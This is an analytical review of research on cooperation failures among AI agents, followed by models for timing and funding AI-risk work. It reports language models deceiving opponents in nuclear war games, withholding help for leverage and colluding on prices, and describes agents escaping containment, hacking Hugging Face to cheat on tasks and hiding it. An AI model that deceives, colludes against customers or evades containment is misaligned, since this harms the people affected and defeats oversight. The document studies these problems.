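The report lists seven conditions that can cause these failures. Two of them, unequal information and weak commitments, match Fearon's explanations for war. Others, such as errors that spread through a network, matter mainly when there are many agents. Hammond and colleagues think these conditions are largely independent of the agents' exact incentives, which supports the agenda's premise. They also agree with the agenda that aligning every agent with its own user would not prevent conflict. A classification like this can show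 that failures are possible, but estimating how likely they are requires other evidence.

### Several powerful agents

Powerful agents might keep promises better than people do if they could read each other's code, but reading the code is not enough. Clifton imagines two robots that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot can read the other's program and see that it is written to cooperate, but can't be sure that the program controls the other's hand. AI systems also lack the signals, such as visible anger, that evolution gave people and that make threats and promises more believable.

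Researchers cannot yet observe a conflict between transformative systems, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, each led by a copy of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the models exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack, and no conflict, respectively.

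All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. An arms race that starts from peace looks like a textbook social dilemma. However, the prompts described some countries as wanting to change the world order, so the peaceful scenario was not fully neutral.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a game that gave them more opportunity to bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, two at a time, as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a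 chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

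The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A deadline removes the future in which an opponent could retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation helps sustain cooperation between rivals. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

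The games also show why private information is hard to share. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, when opponents most needed to know its intentions, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70% of the time.

Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, and their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, however, found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns.

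The set-up may also have encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so a model had little reason to settle for a draw. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may partly explain why Gemini often talked about using its unpredictability as a weapon. It is unclear how much better off both sides could have been if they had settled, and without such a shared gain, a loss is an ordinary defeat rather than a cooperation failure. The games do show that models able to reason about an opponent's beliefs can use that ability to deceive them rather than to reach a settlement.

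### Rivals with powerful services

Two states can fight over AI services even if the services have no goals of their own. Each side may hide how good its services are, and neither can promise that its next breakthrough won't change the balance of power. People also remain responsible for the bargaining, and Clifton does not expect them to bargain rationally in any systematic way. Better forecasting and surveillance could reduce the uncertainty that leads to war, but they could also help one side find a chance to strike first.

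AI can affect a crisis by advising the people in charge. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their officials may still rely on language models for assessments and options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied which state the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

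In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. Payne's figures are much higher partly because they count games, each of which gave a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's study (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). Payne found 64% to 86%, so the difference must also come from something else, such as the opponents' moves, the scenarios or the choice of models.

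Inconsistent advice may be a more immediate problem than aggressive advice. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that consulted such a model once could mistake a chance result for a considered judgement, and a rival would find that government's next move even harder to predict.

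The arms control questions show how a test's format can make models look uncooperative. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with agreements about 70% of the time, but their only choices were to cooperate or not. Jensen and colleagues asked the models a small sample of these questions again, adding "None of the above" as an option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Real arms control negotiations are largely about conditions, so the original percentages probably overstate the models' opposition to agreements.

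### The race between AI companies

AI companies are also rivals with powerful services, and many of their staff think this rivalry makes it hard to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement signed by 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them, but say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

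The race is a social dilemma, as the agenda defines it, only if the companies would all prefer a joint slowdown to a continued race. The remedy then depends on why they keep racing. If a company races only because it fears falling behind, the game is a Stag Hunt, and reliable evidence that the others have slowed would be enough to make it slow too. If it would also speed up to take advantage of the others' slowdown, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement would also need penalties.

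In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In September both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so each had a strong financial reason to keep going if the other stopped.

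Both main obstacles to bargaining are present. A company can hide a training run more easily than a state can hide a missile base, and even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could publish only part of what it saw. If AI can speed up AI research, a few months of secret work might create a lead that rivals could never close, so a company that keeps its promise risks a permanent loss. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown might require even harder negotiations than Cold War arms control did.

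Public agreement was much easier to get. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI backed the idea within 24 hours. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. A month is too short to judge whether the companies will follow through, but a company can agree in public without giving anything up.

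Critics see the calls for a slowdown as self-serving. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and a delay that applies to everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage.

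This criticism can be right even if the companies are in a social dilemma. Sellers who would like to fix prices also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the rest, but their customers are better off if the sellers never solve it. The signatories' account of the pressure they face therefore does not by itself show that the public would gain from a joint slowdown. That depends on how dangerous the race is for everyone else and on whether the rules restrain the leaders more than newcomers.

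The market's reaction gives the critics little support. AI shares fell after the September announcements, but they should have risen if investors expected a profitable cartel. This evidence is indirect because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay the company's share sale, an unlikely choice for someone interested only in profit.

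### Many agents sharing a resource

If general intelligence arises from many interacting systems, or if millions of people have personal agents, most of the participants will be strangers to each other. Together they could do serious damage even if none of them is powerful. Overfishing is a human example, and researchers have turned it into a game for language models.

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, models share a resource such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger proprietary models survived more often. This suggests that some early failures came from a lack of ability.

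Later versions with newer models have given mixed results. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. Restraint is easier in this game than in real fishing, because each agent receives a share of whatever stays in the pool as well as a payment for what it takes.

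Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used a harsher game with eight models. Five agents each need seven units of fish a round, and whatever they leave in the lake doubles, up to a limit. A full lake of 100 units can supply 50 a round, and the agents need only 35. Yet only 52.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving. When the agents could write laws, vote on them and have the software enforce them, the figure rose to 75%. This improvement is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

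Laws barely helped when the lake could not feed everyone. In the hardest version, the limit fell to 56 units, which could supply 28 a round, exactly enough for four agents. The success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost never passed such a law. In seven of the eight models, an agent was less willing to support its own proposal if it turned out to be the one expelled. One Qwen model backed its own proposals 85% of the time when someone else would be expelled and 3% of the time when the proposer would be.

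Rehm then had the agents vote on the same expulsion law, presented in different ways. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in some future crisis. The agents may have found it easier to accept a rule before they knew whom it would hurt, much as two states might accept a lottery before the draw but not after losing. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units also raised the success rate to 27.5%, and in nearly all of those successes all five members were still in the group.

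Better reasoning does not reliably solve these problems. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that could help each other without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help to gain bargaining power, and its private reasoning used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help but did badly because it was not competent enough. Greater capability should fix the incompetence, but it could make the withholding worse.

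In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once. In standard game theory, defection is a self-interested player's best move in a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, so stronger reasoning may make it more common. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but the effect shrank drastically when partners kept changing, as they would in a society of strangers. Mediators and enforceable contracts worked better.

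### Agents that cooperate too well

Pricing agents fail in the opposite way, by cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Fish and colleagues showed that language models can set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Most studies of this kind gave every seller the same model, whereas real competitors may use different ones.

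Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had the cheapest models from four AI companies set prices for four competing firms. The models could see past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Each product costs 1.00 to make. If every firm does the best it can given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33, but they would earn the most together by charging 2.05. At that price, each firm earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08. High prices are therefore hard to sustain, for the same reason that cooperation is hard in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

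Some of the models sustained them anyway. Over 200 rounds, markets run entirely by Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Markets run by GPT captured none, because prices drifted above even 2.05 and drove customers away. This is the clearest cooperation failure of the four, since customers paid more and the firms gained nothing. Successful collusion also destroys value, because almost 24% of customers buy nothing at the price most profitable for the firms, compared with less than 2% at the competitive price.

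Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Models colluded more in markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, than expected from how each model behaved alone. They colluded less in markets that included Claude, because Claude followed its rivals' price cuts. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, since an impatient agent gains more from undercutting now. So differences between agents can weaken or strengthen collusion, depending on the difference.

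How a company sets up its pricing agent can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set one price each round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the part of the setup that leads customers to overpay.

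Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not a language model, but this result from a real market makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory experiments as artificial.

Agents can also work together against their operators. According to Martin, in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents organised themselves to break out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed it. Martin describes no trouble in how the agents cooperated with each other. Research that makes agents better at cooperating could therefore make such incidents worse, unless it also addresses whom they cooperate with.

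### One dominant actor

The premise that cooperation can fail under each form of AI is weakest when one actor dominates. Clifton accepts that this outcome looks better at first sight for avoiding conflict, because a dominant actor has no equal to fight. Research on how rival powers can make credible promises will matter much less if only one power remains. A dominant actor could still do terrible things, but many of them would not be cooperation failures. For example, if it took everything from everyone else without a struggle, the result would be catastrophic for them, but the transfer itself would waste nothing.

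Clifton still hesitates to call this outcome safer, partly because it may be reached through conflict. The risk falls only after one actor has become dominant. Before then, rivals who see they are about to lose power have the same reason to attack as the declining state in Powell's model. Promoting one actor could also intensify the race to become that actor. Clifton adds that scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

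Dominance might not end conflict either. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs extract money from organisations much stronger than they are, and Clifton suggests studying both. An actor with a lot to lose may be an attractive target for threats. A dominant state also contains ministries and factions with different interests, and a dominant AI system might consist of many copies with different instructions. The bargaining problems in the other cases may therefore also arise within a single dominant actor.

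Borah's experiment shows that a dominant player can ruin a shared resource. In some versions of the game, one of the four agents moves last, after seeing what the others have taken. A "boss" has the same extraction limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that is left. Averaged over the six models in the main results, the resource survived in 90% of runs among equals, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. It survived in 13% when the king could also lie to the others about how much was left.

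The kings usually hurt themselves too. With equal power, four copies of GPT-4o-mini earned about 1,032 in total, or roughly 258 each. With a king, the pool collapsed after one round and the whole group earned about 42, so the king earned less than a fifth of what each copy earned with equal power. A more far-sighted king would have left enough for the pool to recover, as GPT-4o did in every run. The experiment is therefore better evidence that nothing checks a dominant actor's mistakes than that its interests must conflict with everyone else's.

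Rehm tested another kind of dominance, letting one agent pass laws without a vote. In the hardest version of the fishing game, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%, though the difference could be due to chance. A dictator can break a deadlock that a majority cannot, but giving the group a reserve or more time to reason worked better in the same game. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of concentrated power depends heavily on whether the group's problem is indecision or overconsumption.

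### How much these games reveal about TAI

The exact rates in these experiments are probably very weak evidence about TAI. In one of Rehm's tests, changing one sentence of the prompt raised the agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Rivera and colleagues caution against treating their results as strong evidence of how such agents would behave in general. Most of the experiments also used small models or models that newer ones had replaced by December 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on 38 games and found that cooperation differs between companies' models and between model generations, so a result about one model may not apply to its successor.

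The games also lack the stakes of a real conflict. A model loses nothing by starting a nuclear war in a simulation, and it may be imitating the novels and strategy textbooks in its training data. In real use, an agent would have a particular owner, access to tools and perhaps a person checking its decisions, and any of these could change how it behaves.

The experiments count against the hope that more intelligent systems will cooperate without any special effort. Models that can plan and reason about an opponent's beliefs have used those abilities to bluff, withhold help and keep prices high. The ability to reason about others is therefore not enough by itself to produce cooperation, but TAI may still cooperate because it may have much better ways of making promises.

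Some patterns may outlast the models because they come from the structure of the game. Any seller who gains from undercutting has a reason to do it, and a player who expects no future dealings has less reason to keep a promise. These patterns also apply to people, which suggests that they do not depend on how a system works inside. But Bichler and colleagues got opposite results by changing what the agents could see and how they set prices, so even a lasting pattern may be a poor guide to what a particular system will do.

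Cooperation can fail among agents, among people using AI services, and in a society of many agents, so researchers have a real problem to study even if they don't know which of these will arrive. But it doesn't follow that the same solution will work in all three. Code inspection may help two AI agents cooperate but not two presidents, and a treaty may restrain governments without affecting millions of shopping agents. Ignoring the form of TAI is easiest to justify for research on general questions, such as when a promise is believable, and hardest for research on how to build a particular safeguard.

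## How uncertain timing affects the value of starting now

People who want to prevent cooperation failures have to choose what to work on while the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain by decades and its form is unknown. Starting now gives the work more time to become useful, but waiting would allow it to target systems that people understand better. Which advantage matters more depends largely on how long the work takes and how much it assumes about the form of AI.

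### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 Global Priorities Project essay on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. A survey shortly before then had given a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 according to leading researchers, so Ord was planning for a threat about 25 to 35 years away.

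His reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who works on it early may choose the wrong problem, duplicate work others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. Cooperation research is especially vulnerable to this. A researcher who took Drexler's 2019 report as a guide might have studied how to coordinate separately developed services, but companies went on to build general language models. Most recent experiments on cooperation between models used systems that newer ones have already replaced.

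One of Ord's four reasons to start early is course setting, which means changing the direction of a whole effort. It is worth more the sooner it happens, because it improves everything that follows. Clifton worried, for example, that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective. If so, establishing this in the first year of a ten-year programme rather than the ninth would prevent eight more years of harmful work.

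Self-improvement is also useful for longer if it comes early. Ord uses the term for lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as those from a university degree. In cooperation research, a game theorist might learn how AI companies train their models, or an institute might earn enough trust to study unreleased models.

Growth means using labour to create more labour. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of the research on AI risk, at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, a field doubles every three to seven years. Training students in cooperation research could therefore multiply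 the work done by the 2040s, but it would add little by 2028.

The last reason is serial depth, which means that some projects have stages that must be done in order. A method for making AI promises believable might need a theory, then experiments, then a working product, and finally an agreement between rivals to use it. If each stage took two years, the project would take eight, however many people worked on it. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. International agreements seem likely to need longer, since governments can't build trust faster by hiring more negotiators.

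Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses, and he made exceptions for early research that can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for a subject, or give a movement something concrete to support. Clifton's agenda fits these exceptions fairly well, because a list of open questions helps other researchers decide what to study even if its own answers become outdated.

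### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A simple rule puts the two kinds of uncertainty together. Suppose a project takes d years and is useful only if TAI arrives after it finishes. Let T be the number of years until TAI arrives, and r the chance that the project fits the form that arrives. Then

value of starting now = P(T > d) × r

A researcher could instead wait k years to learn more about the form of TAI. The project would then finish later but have a higher chance, r′, of fitting:

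value of waiting = P(T > k + d) × r′

Waiting is better only if r′/r is greater than P(T > d)/P(T > k + d). In other words, the gain in relevance has to make up for the greater risk of finishing too late.

The table applies the rule to a five-year project and a five-year wait. The probabilities are illustrative.

| | If TAI is probably distant | If TAI is probably near |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that TAI is more than 5 years away | 0.80 | 0.20 |
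| Chance that TAI is more than 10 years away | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Share of its value that the project keeps if it starts now | 80% | 20% |
| Increase in relevance needed to justify waiting | 23% | 100% |

If everyone knew that TAI was fifty years away, waiting would carry no risk of missing it, and any gain in relevance would justify a delay. In the table, the gain has to be more than 23% in the first column and more than 100% in the second.

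Some projects can't gain that much from waiting, because their chance of fitting cannot rise above 100%. A project that already has an 82% chance can increase it by at most 22%, so it should start now even in the first case. In the second case, any project with at least an even chance should start now. This supports Clifton's choice of questions that apply to many kinds of interaction. Researchers lose little by starting work on a general theory of when promises are believable before anyone knows what TAI will look like.

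Suppose a narrower project, such as a protocol for two agents that can inspect each other's code, has a 40% chance of fitting, and that after five years researchers would know enough to choose a project with a 90% chance. If TAI is probably distant, starting now is worth 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 and waiting is worth 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.59, so waiting is clearly better. If TAI is probably near, starting now is worth 0.08 and waiting is worth 0.09, so waiting is slightly better, but both values are low.

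A shorter project would do much better in that case. If there is a 70% chance that TAI is more than a year away, a one-year project with the same 40% chance of fitting is worth 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28. To match it, the five-year project would need to do 3.5 times as much good if it finished in time. The possibility of early arrival is therefore a reason both to start soon and to choose shorter projects.

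The rule leaves out several factors that could change the answer: diminishing returns (each extra project on a question tends to add less than the one before), neglectedness (how few other people are working on the problem), and the growth of the field if early work attracts new researchers.

The argument for waiting also depends on the assumption that nothing is lost in the meantime. Unlike a funder's money, five years of a researcher's labour can't be saved for later, so waiting makes sense only if the researcher has something better to do. Early research may also help reveal which problems matter, in which case postponing it would delay the very information people were waiting for.

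Another simplification is that r does not depend on when TAI arrives. TAI that arrives in 2030 will probably resemble current systems more than TAI that arrives in 2060, so research on current systems is most likely to apply when there is least time to do it. The rule also gives an unfinished project no value, although *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* raises the possibility that AI agents could finish the work.

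### How neglect and growth change the answer

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do some direct research early. Only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives late. Less total work will therefore go into preparing for early arrival, so today's work on it loses less value to diminishing returns.

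Cotton-Barratt calculated how the value of safety work for AI arriving within 20 years compares with that of work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. On that assumption, going from 10 researchers to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and the value of one extra researcher is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will eventually receive.

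The value of work on early arrival, compared with work on late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

(how likely early arrival is compared with late) × (how relevant today's work is to each) × (total work on late arrival ÷ total work on early arrival)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by their estimates an extra hour of work was worth about three times as much if it targeted early arrival, even though they thought early arrival was much less likely.

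This calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each problem attracts exponentially growing attention, so increasing the total work on a problem by 1% now keeps it 1% higher permanently. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. Work on early arrival therefore no longer has the advantage of adding to a smaller final total, and the comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has received so far. With the median estimates, the ratio of the value of work on early arrival to that of work on late arrival is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

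He expected the truth to lie between the two models, but the inputs are too uncertain to say where. The researchers' estimates of total work, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. The answer also depends heavily on the probability of early arrival, which many forecasters have raised since 2015. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the two models would give 15 and 3, so both would favour work on early arrival. But other inputs have surely changed too, especially how much attention AI safety receives.

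Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns also gives a rule for dividing effort between early and late arrival. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, the total effort on each should be proportional to its probability. With a 30% chance of early arrival, that case should get 30% of all the work ever done on the two. But people in the 2030s and 2040s will do much of the work on late arrival, so researchers today should spend more than 30% of their time on the early case.

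Neglectedness is only one factor in choosing which scenario to focus on. Forethought's research note compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The early scenario is more neglected, but the later ones give people time to build up money, researchers and understanding. According to the note, preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the world would otherwise go well. Its two estimators thought the future without a takeover would be about 30% or 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. On those figures, focusing on 2027 is better only if people could reduce takeover risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in 2035. The estimators said they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

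The note concludes that experienced people who can start immediately do the most to prevent a takeover if they focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives in the next few years. It concludes that funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For work on improving outcomes if no takeover happens, it tentatively favours scenarios where transformative AI is more than ten years away.

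Cooperation research belongs partly to that last group, because great-power war and threats between parties with different values could each ruin the future even without an AI takeover. But the note suggests that people who work on AI safety have more influence over the leading companies now than they will have later. That is a reason to hurry with any safeguard against conflict that has to be built into the companies' products. Some work meant for a later arrival of transformative AI also has to start now. The note's example is an AI safety community in China, which would take years to develop and would matter most if China became a leading developer. Channels between Chinese and American researchers would probably take just as long to build.

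### How fast a funder should spend

A funder faces a slightly different problem, because saved money can earn interest and pay for more work later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, models this choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year it decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on gaining influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

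The model treats research and influence as stocks, which grow when the funder spends on them and shrink as they become outdated. With the default settings, the yearly changes in money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here r is the interest rate, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending mean that returns diminish. Doubling a year's research budget buys only 23% more research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), so steady spending buys more than a rush at the end. Research loses 3% of its value a year, while influence halves in less than three years if the funder doesn't maintain it. The factor c falls as more groups compete to influence developers.

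Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t and Q(t) is the chance of success if it does. The last term reduces the value of distant successes by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first. Users can define success as they like, for instance as preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, so the model could also cover cooperation failures.

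The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and tentatively recommended at least 5%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule raises the model's measure of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at once, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The case for spending somewhat more than 3% is therefore much stronger than the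 case for spending 35%.

The model can also include a late warning, when the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive and quickly spends some of its remaining money. Doubling the research budget during the warning buys only about 3.5% more research, but doubling the stock of research built up beforehand makes the last-minute work 23% more productive. Even so, a six-month warning in which the funder spends 10% of its money raises the measure of success by 36%. A warning also makes it slightly better to spend more beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

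Cook later used the model to estimate how much a funder gains from knowing the date, comparing two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. If the early forecast was right, a funder who had planned for it scored 0.213 on the measure of success, and one who had planned for the later date scored 0.178. If the later forecast was right, the scores were 0.172 for the correct plan and 0.127 for the wrong one. Planning for the right forecast therefore raised the score by 20% in the first case and 35% in the second. But a funder who moved from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast gained almost nothing by changing plans. A funder who is unsure can therefore act without a much better forecast, though one who is confident in the wrong forecast could do much worse than with the correct plan.

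Michael Dickens built a simpler model, in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research without knowing how much is enough. If total spending is too low when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first fifty years.

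In both models, the recommended spending rate is higher when AGI is likely to arrive sooner, but Dickens's rates never go above 5%. One reason is that his funder has a use for money after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's does not. An earlier version of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and the recommended share to spend each decade was much larger. So whether a funder should spend 5% or 30% a year depends partly on what money will be worth after TAI, which nobody knows.

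### How far to trust the spending models

Cook and Corlouer's model has around forty adjustable inputs. Cook reported thinking about each estimate for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. The rate at which research loses value matters especially to anyone who does not know what form AI will take. Cook guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. But the model's default loss of 3% a year leaves 43% of all research useful by then. Other kinds of research may last longer, which could explain the difference, but a funder who pays mainly for experiments on current models should assume a faster loss.

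The amount of money available is also uncertain. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money cuts the measure of success by about 31%. A much poorer funder should also spend a smaller share at first and save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve.

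The model also handles late warnings incorrectly. It lowers the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 to make last-minute research less productive, but the effect wrongly depends on the units used. If the funder spends $100 million and counts in millions, the spending term falls from 100^0.3 = 4.0 to 100^0.05 = 1.3, as intended. If it counts the same sum in billions, the term rises from 0.1^0.3 = 0.5 to 0.1^0.05 = 0.9, which makes last-minute research more productive. The spending rates in the table assume no warning, so this problem does not affect them, but it makes the estimated benefit of a warning hard to trust.

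The assumption of a single funder is harder to fix. If several funders share a goal, each may hold back, hoping another will pay, and the best plan for one depends on what the rest do. Funders can also run out of good projects, although the model assumes they can always buy a little more research. In a small field, the next grant may go to a weak project, or careless spending may damage the field's reputation. Cooperation research would probably run out of good projects sooner than AI safety as a whole.

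Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it largely ignores research that the funder does not pay for. If universities and companies will solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. This weakness is less serious for questions that few others are studying, so it may matter less for cooperation failures than for the safety of individual systems, which AI companies have their own reasons to work on.

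### Planning without a date

The spending models require a probability for every year. Someone who doesn't trust any such forecast can look for plans that work reasonably well across a wide range of dates. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord warns planners against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever plausible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should still prepare, even though it will probably stay quiet. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which may not happen until there is only time for a hasty response.

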